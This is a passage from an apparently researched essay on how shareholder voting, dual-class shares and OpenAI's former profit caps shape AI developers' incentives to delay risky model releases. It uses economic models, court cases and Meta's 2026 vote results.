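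Applied to the formula V + λH, this result means that a vote selects the λ of the median share if each shareholder has their own λ and they all measure harm in the same way. If the delay in the example changes market value by −5, it passes once the owners of more than half of the shares have a λ above 0.01. But H combines different kinds of harm, such as accidents, deliberate misuse and lost jobs. Shareholders who weigh these differently have several social aims, even if they call them all safety. A mission with one clear measure is probably easier to sustain by voting than a broad one.

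The model assumes a fixed group with an odd number of voters, who have equal votes and different tastes, and a smooth trade-off between the aims. Where no stable policy exists, the company still adopts a policy, but which one depends more on procedure. If any of several activist shareholders might make the next proposal, each can pass a different policy, and outsiders cannot predict which one will pass. If one person always makes the proposals, the outcome is usually predictable, although a small change in that person's preferences can occasionally cause a large change in policy.

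### The largest shareholder

In *Majority Voting and Corporate Control*, DeMarzo (1993) studied shareholders who disagree because of missing markets, as A, B and C do. He found that a plan that is stable under majority voting is almost always the best plan for the largest shareholder.

A counting argument shows why. Take a stable plan and a shareholder who would like to change it and owns b percent of the shares. If the plan has at least two features to adjust, somebody can design a small change that leaves this shareholder exactly indifferent, by combining something they want with something they dislike. Let s percent of the shares favour the change and o percent oppose it but favour its reverse, and let d percent belong to anyone who already has their ideal plan and opposes both. A tiny concession would bring the indifferent shareholder over to either side. Since the plan is stable, neither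 side can then have more than half of the votes:

s + b ≤ 50 and o + b ≤ 50

All the shares together make up 100 percent, so s + o + b + d = 100. Adding the two inequalities and substituting gives d ≥ b. Somebody must therefore have their ideal plan already, and must own at least as many shares as any dissatisfied shareholder. (The argument leaves out coincidences, such as two shareholders with identical tastes.)

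When plans differ in only one feature, such as the length of the delay, nobody can design a compromise of this kind, which is why B could win in that case without being the largest shareholder. When plans differ in more than one feature, only A's favourite plan could be stable in the example. But B and C hold 60 percent between them, so they can outvote A if they agree on a change, and there is a change they both prefer unless they want to move in exactly opposite directions. DeMarzo's theorem identifies the winner if a stable plan exists, but it doesn't guarantee that one does.

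Meirowitz and colleagues point out that a shareholder with more than half of the votes gets their favourite plan, however many dimensions there are. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX are in this position. Control with less than half is harder to define. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* recounts that a court treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder when he had 22 percent of its voting stock. Delaware's lawmakers then decided that nobody with less than a third of the votes can count as controlling through stock ownership alone.

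DeMarzo also examined a company in which a group of shareholders sits on the board and decides what the others may vote on. The other shareholders then have no influence on the company's plan. Voters in the model by Meirowitz and colleagues have a little more power, because a proposer must offer a majority something at least as good as the existing plan. In both models, owning shares is worth much less to shareholders who have no say in what is put to a vote.

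### How large a majority makes a plan stable?

A company can protect its plan by requiring a supermajority to change it. Tvede and Crès, in *Voting in Assemblies of Shareholders and Incomplete Markets*, worked out how large the majority must be to ensure that every economy of the kind they study has a stable plan. With S possible events and J companies whose shares people can trade, the required share of the votes is

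(S − J) / (S − J + 1)

Trading leads shareholders to agree on what the J companies' shares are worth, so they can disagree only about the S − J missing markets. The example has two events, accident and no accident, and one company, which leaves one missing market. The formula then gives a threshold of one half, so a simple majority is enough. The threshold rises to two thirds with two missing markets and to 90 percent with nine. An AI developer faces a great many uninsurable events, so under the formula, its shareholders must be close to unanimous.

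The formula covers the worst case, so some companies will have stable plans under weaker rules. It also assumes that people can hold unlimited positions, that no company's payoffs duplicate another's, and that shareholders vote after trading has ended and expect the result not to affect prices.

A lower majority threshold can prevent cycles when shareholders' views are not too polarised. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) note that if preferences can take any form, cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity. They show that a 64 percent rule eliminates every cycle, given one restriction on each voter's preferences and another on how preferences vary across the population. In their 1991 paper, they add that no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite under such a rule.

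The figure comes from geometry. Suppose that voters' favourite plans are spread evenly over a triangle, and that every proposal to change the current plan splits the voters along a straight line. A line through the triangle's centre of gravity can leave at most five ninths of the area, or about 56 percent, on one side. If the plan in force is the one at the centre, no proposal can win more than 56 percent against it. In Crès and Tvede, in *Production in Incomplete Markets*, the general limit is

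1 − (a/(a + 1))ᵃ

where a grows with the number of dimensions. It never exceeds 1 − 1/e, which is about 63.2 percent.

The mean voter among shareholders is roughly the average shareholder of the Drèze criterion. Crès and Tvede prove that requiring 64 percent of the votes to change a plan can make the Drèze plan stable, so voting can protect the plan that side payments would justify. Their proof assumes that shareholders' state prices and holdings depend linearly on their circumstances, and that those circumstances are spread smoothly around a single peak. A, B and C are three separate blocks, which violates the second condition. If the company had already adopted the delay, 75 percent of the votes would overturn it, more than the 64 percent required.

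Supermajority rules also shift power away from the median. In the choice of length, if any change requires more than 64 percent, nobody can lengthen a delay without A's consent, because B and C together have only 60 percent. A and B, with 75 percent, can still shorten one, so any delay between 2 and 14 days is stable. Under an 80 percent rule, every length from 2 to 202 days is stable, because no change can pass without both A and C. Tvede and Crès call high majority rules conservative for this reason.

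### Trading before the vote

Unlike citizens, shareholders can buy more votes. Suppose C buys B's 35 percent before the meeting and everyone's state prices stay the same. C now has 60 percent of the votes, and the delay passes by simple majority. The delay is worth 12 to C, who could offer B a generous premium for the shares. A, who had no part in the deal, loses 2.8.

If the company requires more than 64 percent to change its plan, the result depends on which plan was in force before the vote:

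| Shares | Plan in force | Outcome if more than 50% can change it | Outcome if more than 64% must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40, B 35, C 25 | Release | Release | Release |
| A 40, B 35, C 25 | Delay | Release | Release |
| A 40, C 60 | Release | Delay | Release |
| A 40, C 60 | Delay | Delay | Delay |

Investors seem to pay for votes. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, 2026) reports that earlier research consistently found that shares with votes cost more on average than equivalent claims without them. Studies that construct the non-voting claim artificially find that the difference is largest around shareholder meetings, which suggests that buyers care about ordinary proposals as well as takeovers. The premium is negative at some companies, which is hard to explain with a model based only on takeover battles.

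*Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) models many investors who trade shares in a competitive market, then see the same news about a proposal, and then vote on it. The proposal has an uncertain value that is the same for all of them, but each investor also likes or dislikes it for private reasons, such as social preferences or a different time horizon.

In the model, there is only one possible outcome when a board decides on a proposal. If the proposal is likely to go ahead, investors who like it value the company more and buy shares from those who don't. If it is likely to fail, its opponents buy. When shareholders decide, their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If investors expect the proposal to pass, those who dislike it sell to those who like it, and the new owners pass it. If investors expect it to fail, the same company can reject it. Two developers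 with identical AI models and finances could therefore end up with different owners and different release policies. Multiple possible outcomes are more likely when investors disagree strongly and can trade easily.

Easier trading can also leave shareholders worse off. Three different investors matter here:

- The median voter among those who hold shares after trading determines the decision.
- The marginal shareholder, who is indifferent between buying and selling, sets the share price.
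- The average shareholder after trading determines welfare, which the model defines as the average valuation of the people who owned the shares at the start.

When trading becomes easier, investors with extreme views can buy more shares, which may make the median voter more extreme. If this moves the median voter away from the average shareholder, shareholder welfare falls, and this can happen even as the share price rises. A higher price after a vote is therefore unreliable evidence that shareholders as a group are better off, and the effect on outsiders is a separate question.

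In the model, which leaves out directors' expertise and self-interest, easier trading always raises shareholder welfare when a board decides. But a board does better than a shareholder vote only if it serves the people who will own the shares after trading. Even original owners who disagree with such a board's policy gain, because they can sell at a better price. A developer's founders might therefore maximise the proceeds of an IPO by appointing a board that suits the buyers, which could mean giving up their original objective.

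Share trading weakens supermajority rules as well. Crès and Tvede give an example in which two plans can replace each other indefinitely, even under a rule very close to unanimity. If shareholders expect a new plan to win, those who dislike it sell their shares to those who like it, until it has enough votes. Expectations can then reverse, and the old plan returns in the same way. A supermajority rule is therefore a more dependable safeguard when some votes belong to people who cannot or will not sell.

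A company can also separate votes from ownership when it is founded. *Corporate Governance* (Harris and Raviv, 1988) derives conditions under which electing managers by simple majority, with one vote per share, is socially optimal. It also finds that an unconstrained entrepreneur would instead issue one security carrying only votes and another carrying only profits, which is not socially optimal. The special share held by Anthropic's founders resembles the votes-only security.

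### When shareholders have different information

A, B and C might instead value a dollar after an accident the same way and all want the most valuable plan, but have different evidence about which plan that is. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a reason to trust a vote in that case. As the economist McMurray restates it, the majority is likely to be right if one of two options is objectively better and each voter independently has even a slight tendency to identify it. Any two of A, B and C can outvote the third, so if each judges correctly 60 percent of the time, the vote is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 equal shareholders, it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

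Adding voters does little to make a vote more accurate if they tend to make the same errors. Investors learn about an AI model's risks largely from what its developer publishes, so if that information is wrong, most of them will probably be wrong too.

Voters who share an aim may also have reason to vote against their own evidence. A vote affects the result only if the others are almost evenly split, so a careful shareholder considers what such a split would imply. *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting* (Barry, Pinnington and Zhao, 2025) models a large shareholder among many small ones, where the small ones support managers only on strong evidence. If the small shareholders are evenly split, many of them must have seen such evidence, so the large one can reasonably vote yes despite some doubts. The effect weakens if everyone relies on the same public source, such as the advisory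 firm Institutional Shareholder Services, because other people's votes then reveal little new information.

Barry and colleagues applied this to the three largest index-fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which support 90 to 95 percent of management's proposals, compared with 82 percent for small shareholders. They estimated from votes on executive pay that Vanguard and BlackRock have no detectably stronger preference for management's proposals than small shareholders do, and that State Street has only a slightly stronger one. The paper is still a draft, and its results depend on the model being right. If they hold up, a fund's record of voting against safety proposals would be poor evidence that its managers do not value safety.

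Unequal holdings raise another problem because the largest shareholder may not be the best informed. *Voting in Shareholders Meetings* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2021) compares voting rules on the assumption that most shareholders want whatever raises the company's value. An early version of the paper shows that one share, one vote works better than one person, one vote for any distribution of shares, even if the largest holders know least, because a large shareholder with weak evidence can vote only some of their shares.

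Votes that can be divided more finely work even better. Say two shareholders each have evidence that favours a release by odds of two to one, and a third has independent evidence that favours waiting by five to one. The first two shareholders' odds combine to four to one for release, so the evidence overall favours waiting by five to four. But if each person has one indivisible vote, release wins by two votes to one. If shareholders could cast any fraction of a vote, they could match it to the strength of their evidence, and waiting would win. Bouton and colleagues prove that shareholders can use all their information when votes are fully divisible, however the company distributes the votes, provided that everyone has at least one.

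The ranking of voting rules can change if managers choose what goes to a vote. Shareholders are sometimes more likely to reject a proposal under a cruder rule, and a manager who fears the embarrassment of rejection may hold back bad proposals. In some cases that benefit outweighs the mistakes the rule causes. In all of these results, the best decision means the one best for shareholders. Better use of information would help shareholders see that an accident was more likely than they thought, but it would not give them a reason to count the losses of outsiders.

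### When a vote maximises market value

A shareholder vote leads to value maximisation, or close to it, under any of these conditions:

- Spanning and competitivity hold, and shareholders care only about their own money and bear little of the harm to outsiders. The voting rule then makes no difference.
- The company is choosing along one dimension, and the owner of the median share wants the highest share price, for instance because they are about to sell.
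- One shareholder has more than half of the votes and wants the highest share price.
- Shareholders all want the highest market value and differ only in their evidence, and their errors are mostly independent. The vote will then probably find the right plan, with no guarantee.

It leads elsewhere, or nowhere definite, under these:

- Markets are missing and one shareholder's view prevails. The company then maximises its value at that person's state prices. In the example, any delay from 2 to 202 days is best at some state price between A's and C's.
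- Owners of more than half of the shares put enough weight on harm to outsiders, and safety is the only aim they weigh against market value.
- Shareholders disagree about two or more aims besides market value, and nobody has a majority. The result then depends on who controls the agenda.
- A supermajority rule preserves an earlier plan that most shareholders would replace with a more valuable one.
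- Investors expect the company to put some other aim first, and those who share that aim buy enough shares to make it happen.

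## Would shareholders give up profit for safety, and could their votes carry it?

Shareholders can vote to approve a costly delay if the owners of more than half the shares care enough about outsiders. How much they need to care depends on how much of the company they own.

Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a company should serve its shareholders' welfare, which includes the ethical concerns they act on elsewhere in their lives. Someone who pays extra for an electric car because she worries about pollution may also want a company she owns to pollute less, even if her shares lose value. Milton Friedman thought that companies should make money and leave shareholders to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree with him about charitable gifts, which shareholders can make just as well themselves, but not about cases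 where the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For example, shareholders who give Walmart's profits from high-capacity gun magazines to gun-control campaigns may prevent fewer deaths than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

Releasing an AI model early has the same problem. In the example, the release earns the company 5 and exposes outsiders to an expected loss of 500, and shareholders could not use the 5 to undo an accident.

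### How much a shareholder has to care

Assume again that investors can buy accident cover at a price of 0.05, so all shareholders agree that the delay would lower the company's market value by 5. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of the shares that someone owns, and let w be the amount of their own money they would give up to spare outsiders one dollar of harm. The delay costs this shareholder 5θ, and they value the benefit to outsiders at 500w. They vote for it if

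w > θ/100

With the example's figures in millions of dollars, this gives:

| Shareholder | Cost of the delay to them | Smallest w that makes them support it |
|---|---|---|
| A, with 40% | $2 million | 0.004 |
| A founder with 10% | $500,000 | 0.001 |
| Someone with $25,000 of shares in a $2 trillion developer | 6 cents | about one eight-billionth |

Small shareholders are more likely to support the delay because it costs each of them almost nothing, yet saves outsiders the same 500 million dollars whoever votes for it. A large shareholder could still be more cautious than a small one, but would have to care much more about outsiders.

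Each person has their own weight w, and λ is the weight the company acts on. A shareholder who owns a fraction θ of the company wants it to act on a λ of w/θ. If two shareholders both have a w of 0.001, the one who owns 10 percent wants a λ of 0.01 and is indifferent about the delay, while the one who owns 1 percent wants a λ of 0.1 and firmly supports the delay.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses nearly the same rule but also counts what the delay costs the other shareholders, which raises the threshold slightly, to about θ/99. When ownership is spread over very many people, θ is close to zero, and anyone with a w above zero votes for every safety measure whose total benefit exceeds its total cost. Majority voting then gives the result a benevolent planner would choose, provided most investors care at least slightly about others. If most have a w of exactly zero,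 voting achieves nothing for outsiders.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984, it could either release a toxic substance, PFOA, into the Ohio River or pay to incinerate it. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million in harm, but DuPont chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of the company, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have gained from polluting if w, the weight they put on harm to others, was below about 0.01. Incineration would have cost an investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, since Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision, and it ignores damages DuPont might later have to pay.

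The prediction about small shareholders depends on an assumption that Hart and Zingales changed between the two papers. In 2017 they supposed that shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their holding. The person with 25,000 dollars of shares would then weigh a loss of 6 cents against 6.25 dollars of harm, and the threshold would be a w of 0.01 for every shareholder, large or small. They made this assumption to keep the social benefit from overwhelming the profit for small shareholders, but by 2022 they considered it ad hoc and dropped it. The case for relying on small shareholders depends on which version is closer to how people think, which is an empirical question.

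There is decent evidence that many people have a w above zero. Broccardo and colleagues cite field experiments in which investors preferred socially responsible investments despite expecting a lower return. But their model assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to an investor, however much the investor stands to lose. This is a reasonable approximation when the loss is 6 cents, but a poor one for an employee with 10 million dollars of stock in a two-trillion-dollar developer. A delay that cost the company 5 million dollars would cost her 25 dollars, but a longer one that cut its value by 5 percent would cost her 500,000. She might well oppose the longer delay even if it spared outsiders proportionately more harm.

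### Selling to a bidder who will drop the delay

Shareholders who would vote for safety may still sell their shares to someone who will abandon it. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

Suppose the developer is worth 995 if investors expect it to delay releasing a model and 1,000 if they expect it to go ahead. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price valuing the company at 998. He announces that if he gets more than half of them, he will release the model and force out the remaining shareholders at 996. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold at 998 can buy back in at 995. If it succeeds, she gets 998 instead of 996. She makes more money by selling either way, and since her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, she hardly feels responsible for it. Everyone reasons like this, so the bid succeeds, even if all of them would have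 voted for the delay.

In the previous section's trading models, shareholders who disliked a plan sold to those who liked it, but here the plan's supporters sell too.

The drift only goes from careful to careless. A buyer who wanted to make a careless developer careful would have to pay at least 1,000 for a company that would then be worth 995. Hart and Zingales assume that people take harm into account when they feel responsible for a decision, but get no lasting satisfaction from having prevented it, so nobody wants to bear that loss. Even people who would get some satisfaction would prefer somebody else to pay.

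Hart and Zingales acknowledge that US law has made this kind of takeover very difficult. Delaware's courts have more or less ruled out forcing shareholders out at a price well below the original offer. Many companies can also use a poison pill, which lets the other shareholders buy new stock cheaply if a bidder acquires too much. This in effect forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote first. A two-trillion-dollar developer would have few possible buyers anyway. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors and fund managers mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

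Concerned shareholders could instead refuse to own a developer that releases too early. Broccardo and colleagues find this much less effective than voting. A manager who cares only about the share price would choose the delay only if the boycott lowered that price by more than the 5 that the delay costs. But when concerned investors sell, others buy the cheaper shares and push the price back up. According to a review they cite, divestment has little or no effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, except in the very short term. Selling also transfers votes to people who care less about outsiders. It has an advantage over voting when most investors are completely selfish, because the concerned minority would lose any vote.

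*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, and credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with doing so first, in 2023. The chapter argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but gave large stakes in future profits to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups superstakeholders. They don't need votes to influence a developer, because they can threaten to withdraw research labor or computing power that it can't easily replace.

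That is a plausible account of pressure on a private company, and it fits the employee with 10 million dollars of stock. It is less useful for predicting how the public will vote once a developer has listed. It also assumes that a stake in the profits gives people a reason to want more of them. That is reasonable, but some employees joined these companies because of the mission and may have an unusually high w.

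### Owners of the whole market

A shareholder who does not care about strangers may still want the delay if an accident would damage other companies they hold shares in. Suppose someone owns the same fraction θ of every listed company, and a fraction s of outsiders' losses would fall on listed companies other than the developer. The delay costs this owner 5θ and saves them 500sθ. The θ cancels, so they gain if s is above 0.01, whether they have a few thousand dollars in an index fund or billions.

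A cyberattack that shut down banks and factories would probably pass the 1 percent mark easily, but a chatbot that harmed teenagers might not, because most of that harm would never affect any company's profits.

Competition between developers complicates the calculation. If a delay sends customers to another developer in the same portfolio, the owner loses less than 5θ. But if that developer's model is just as dangerous, the delay also prevents less harm. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for a company whose only competitor has chosen the harmful technology, but do not resolve it. They also warn that managers who serve diversified owners may compete less hard and raise prices, even without agreeing to do so.

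People who own the whole market rarely cast the votes themselves. Fund managers vote for them and gain little from doing it well, as Griffin describes in *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026). Suppose a manager's funds own 5 percent of every listed company, s is 10 percent, and the manager charges a yearly fee of 0.05 percent of assets. The delay would raise the value of the funds by $2.25 million and the manager's fees by $1,125 a year, which would not pay for much research into AI risk. Competing funds with the same shares would get the same benefit without doing the research.

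US regulators have nevertheless made voting practically compulsory for these managers, which gives the managers more reason to vote than to vote well. Griffin says they often apply general rules across thousands of companies and treat voting as a compliance task. This matters because of their size. Research he cites found that Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held over 20 percent of the shares of the large companies in the S&P 500 index and cast almost a quarter of the votes at those companies' annual meetings.

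The law also limits what fund managers may take into account. Private pension funds must act solely in the interest of their members and for the purpose of providing benefits. Hart and Zingales note that people usually interpret this duty in financial terms, and that many other funds follow the same rules. A pension fund could therefore probably justify a vote for the delay by arguing that it would benefit the fund's other holdings, but not by arguing that it would benefit strangers.

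Directors have no duty to protect their shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the interests of investors who own the whole market, but Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected the claim. *Corporate Value(s)* (Fisch and Schwartz, 2026) quotes the court as saying that directors "do not become fiduciaries for the stockholders as individuals" and that their task is to increase the value of the firm.

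Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street now let customers choose from a menu of voting policies. In principle, this could return votes to the small, diversified owners who have most reason to be cautious. Fisch and Schwartz would prefer fund managers to keep the votes and ask their customers what they value. Unlike Hart and Zingales, they think a company should adopt whatever values maximise its long-term economic value, partly because shareholders disagree about values and lack the expertise to apply them to business decisions.

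### How shareholders have voted on AI

US shareholders have not voted on anything like a delayed release. Their proposals on AI are mostly requests for the company to publish a report, and the board can ignore the result of the vote. A shareholder could support such a report purely to learn about risks to profits, or oppose it as useless while caring a great deal about safety, so the votes are a weak measure of w.

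Meta's meeting of 27 May 2026 included two proposals on AI. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reproduces the results that Meta filed with the securities regulator. The proposal for a report on oversight of AI data use received 503.7 million votes for and 4,446.9 million against, or 10.2 percent support. But Mark Zuckerberg alone had 3,418.9 million votes, according to the blog post *Meta AGM Results*, which took the number from the company's proxy statement. If he voted against, the other shareholders cast 1,028.1 million votes against, and their support was

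503.7 / (503.7 + 1,028.1) = 32.9 percent

The blog assumes that he opposed every shareholder proposal. This is almost certainly right, because the votes in favour and the abstentions together were always far fewer than his own votes.

| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
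| Tie executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

The two AI proposals and the child-safety proposal would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, since most of the other votes were also against them. But the other shareholders did want more power, and the proposal on the dual-class structure would have passed easily on their votes alone.

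According to UAO Research (2026), shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Lyft in 2025 all failed, with support ranging from single digits to the low teens. At IBM, a proposal on bias in AI got 2.4 percent in April 2026. Meta's filing shows that the proposal that won 27.1 percent in 2026 was about executive pay, so UAO Research is mistaken in treating it as an AI proposal and citing it as evidence that support is rising. Support for the report on AI data has barely changed, since PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* lists an earlier vote on the subject at 9.93 percent.

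These figures are far below what the θ/100 rule would suggest for a company with many small owners. Fund managers' habits probably explain part of the gap. Many shareholders may also doubt that a report would prevent any harm, or may feel responsible for only their own small part of it, as in the 2017 model. There is little sign so far of a cautious majority that founders are holding back.

Shareholders may also find it harder to put such questions to a vote. Fisch and Schwartz report that Congress is considering repealing the rule that lets shareholders place proposals on a company's ballot. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has backed the contested view that purely advisory proposals are illegal under state law. Fisch and Schwartz want to keep the rule because shareholders, unlike customers and employees, have few other ways to tell managers what they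 value.

### Ten votes per share

Meta's other shareholders could not have passed any of these proposals even if they had all voted in favor. On the AI data report, they cast only 31 percent of the votes for and against.

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. At the May meeting, Class B made up 16 percent of the shares present and 66 percent of the votes. If a founder owns a fraction x of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

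10x / (1 + 9x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs one eleventh of the stock to hold half of the votes. About 13.5 percent of the stock gives the founder 61 percent of the votes, which is roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta if all his shares are Class B. Matching Elon Musk's 82 percent of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, would take about 31 percent of the stock in ten-vote shares. Alphabet also has ten-vote Class B shares, held mainly by Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and a third class with no votes, which it can use to pay employees or buy other companies without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

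Zuckerberg's votes can also decide who sits on Meta's board. John Elkann was re-elected as a director with 82.7 percent support, but only 44.6 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders were for him.

Ten-vote shares also lower how much the person in control must care about outsiders to support the delay. A founder who needs half of the stock to control a one-vote company supports it only if their w is above 0.005. With ten-vote shares, the founder needs only one eleventh of the stock, and a w of about 0.0009 is enough. Because the founder owns less stock, they also lose less from other choices that lower the share price, whether or not those choices help anyone. At Anthropic, a share with no claim on profits gives the founders a majority in general shareholder votes, but a separate trust elects most of the directors.

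Research on companies with more than one class of shares mostly concerns that second problem. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found in 2010 that the value of such US companies rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that multi-class companies were worth more than similar one-class companies when they listed, but that the premium disappeared, on average, within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after listing, companies whose special shares lasted forever traded at a substantial discount to those whose special shares had an expiry date.

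The pattern suggests that investors value a founder's control early on, when the founder's vision matters most, and trust it less later. Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the early stage, though both have done far better than the average company. None of these studies measured safety. A founder would lower the share price by either wasting money or spending it to protect outsiders, so the studies could not distinguish between the two.

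### Leaving safety to one founder

A founder with most of the votes can stop amoral drift. No bidder can take over Meta without Zuckerberg's agreement, and no activist investor can replace its board. Hart and Zingales list shares with extra votes among the ways a founder who wants a responsible company can keep it responsible after selling most of it. A controlling founder also knows that their vote decides the matter, so they can't excuse a harmful choice by thinking it would have happened anyway. If the company has several social aims, founder control avoids the endless voting cycles that divided shareholders can produce.

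All of this protects whatever the founder wants. Zuckerberg's votes would protect a λ of zero as well as a λ of one, and neither he nor any successor who inherits the votes has to keep an earlier promise. xAI dropped its public benefit status while Musk controlled it. The founder's estimate of the risk matters just as much, because shareholders with better evidence could not overrule him if he thought an accident much less likely than it was.

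Hart and Zingales also worry about competence, because control that nobody can challenge protects bad managers. A charitable foundation can safely let like-minded people choose their own successors, since its main task is to decide who gets the money, but a company has to compete.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard are more pessimistic about letting self-appointed people decide how much of other investors' profit to give up. In an abstract published by LexBlog, they say that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had given such people power over its investors. They conclude that these people harmed Ben & Jerry's investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI developers, and a founder with a large stake at least shares the financial losses.

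An expiry date on the ten-vote shares would limit the damage a bad founder could do, and Jackson's comparison suggests that investors would welcome it. Its effect on safety is harder to predict. The votes would pass to owners who have more reason than the founder to want caution, according to the θ/100 rule. But fund managers would cast many of those votes, and at Meta two thirds of the votes Zuckerberg does not control were cast against even a report on AI data.

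## What did capping investors' profits do to OpenAI's incentives?

Ten-vote shares change who controls a company but don't limit investors' profits. In 2019 OpenAI tried capping its investors' profits. A cap can change how much risk investors want the company to take and who gets the money if the company becomes enormously profitable. OpenAI's cap had more effect on who would get the money than on how much risk investors wanted.

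### The 2019 partnership

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) later explained that this was far more than donors would give. So it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that the nonprofit controlled, and offered investors and employees a share of the profits up to a limit.

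OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each cap separately and expected later rounds to have lower multiples. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only directors without a stake could vote on payouts.

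OpenAI never published the later caps. Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple for new investors. It also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The reports are credible, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. The increase hardly mattered in practice, because OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025.

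Accounts of the cap on Microsoft's profits also conflict. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* puts it at 100 times Microsoft's investment, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Fortune's account fits OpenAI's announcement better.

### When a cap changes an investor's choice

Consider a first-round investor who put in 10 million dollars and can receive at most 1 billion. If R is what the stake would pay without a cap, the investor receives

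min(R, 1 billion)

which means the smaller of the two. Suppose the investor cares only about the average payoff and can choose between a safe plan and a gamble that pays off half the time and otherwise pays nothing.

| Plan | Average payoff without the cap | Average payoff with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Near the cap: a certain 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Near the cap: an even chance of 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
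| Far below: a certain 0.09 billion | 0.09 billion | 0.09 billion |
| Far below: an even chance of 0.3 billion | 0.15 billion | 0.15 billion |

Near the cap, the investor switches from the gamble to the safe plan, because the extra 2 billion from a win would go to the nonprofit. Far below the cap, the investor gambles with or without it. A cap of 100 times therefore does not discourage a young company's investors from taking ordinary commercial risks. TechCrunch reported worries in 2019 that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that, as of May 2025, the company had yet to record a profit and had lost around 5 billion dollars the year before. Investors with single-digit caps would have approached their caps much sooner, at least on paper.

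The delayed release from earlier sections shows the same thing. The delay costs the company 10 and has a 5 percent chance of saving it 100. Suppose investors together are entitled to the first 1,000 of the company's value and the nonprofit gets the rest.

| Company's value if it releases now and has no accident | Effect of the delay on investors | Effect of the delay on the nonprofit's money |
|---|---|---|
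| 500 | −5 | 0 |
| 1,040 | +3 | −8 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −5 |

In the middle row, the delay lowers the company's value from 1,040 to 1,030, but the investors still collect their full 1,000. An accident would have left them 940, so the delay spares them a 5 percent chance of losing 60. They therefore favour it even if they don't care about outsiders. In the bottom row, they get 1,000 whatever happens, so they have no financial reason to favour or oppose the delay.

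A fixed cap can also make investors impatient. If waiting another year would double an investment's uncapped return from $1 billion to $2 billion, an uncapped investor would wait, but an investor capped at $1 billion would only get the same amount a year later. That delay makes the payout worth about 9 percent less to someone who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. If the caps really were going to rise by 20 percent a year, that would have removed this reason to hurry but left less for the nonprofit.

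### Why it matters that nobody owns the nonprofit

The cap didn't make the gamble less profitable. In the near-cap case above, the nonprofit gets nothing from the safe plan and an average of 1 billion from the gamble. If its directors wanted as much money as possible, they would choose the gamble and oppose the delay in the middle row. Since the nonprofit controlled the company, if it had behaved like an ordinary owner, capping investors' profits could have made the company more reckless.

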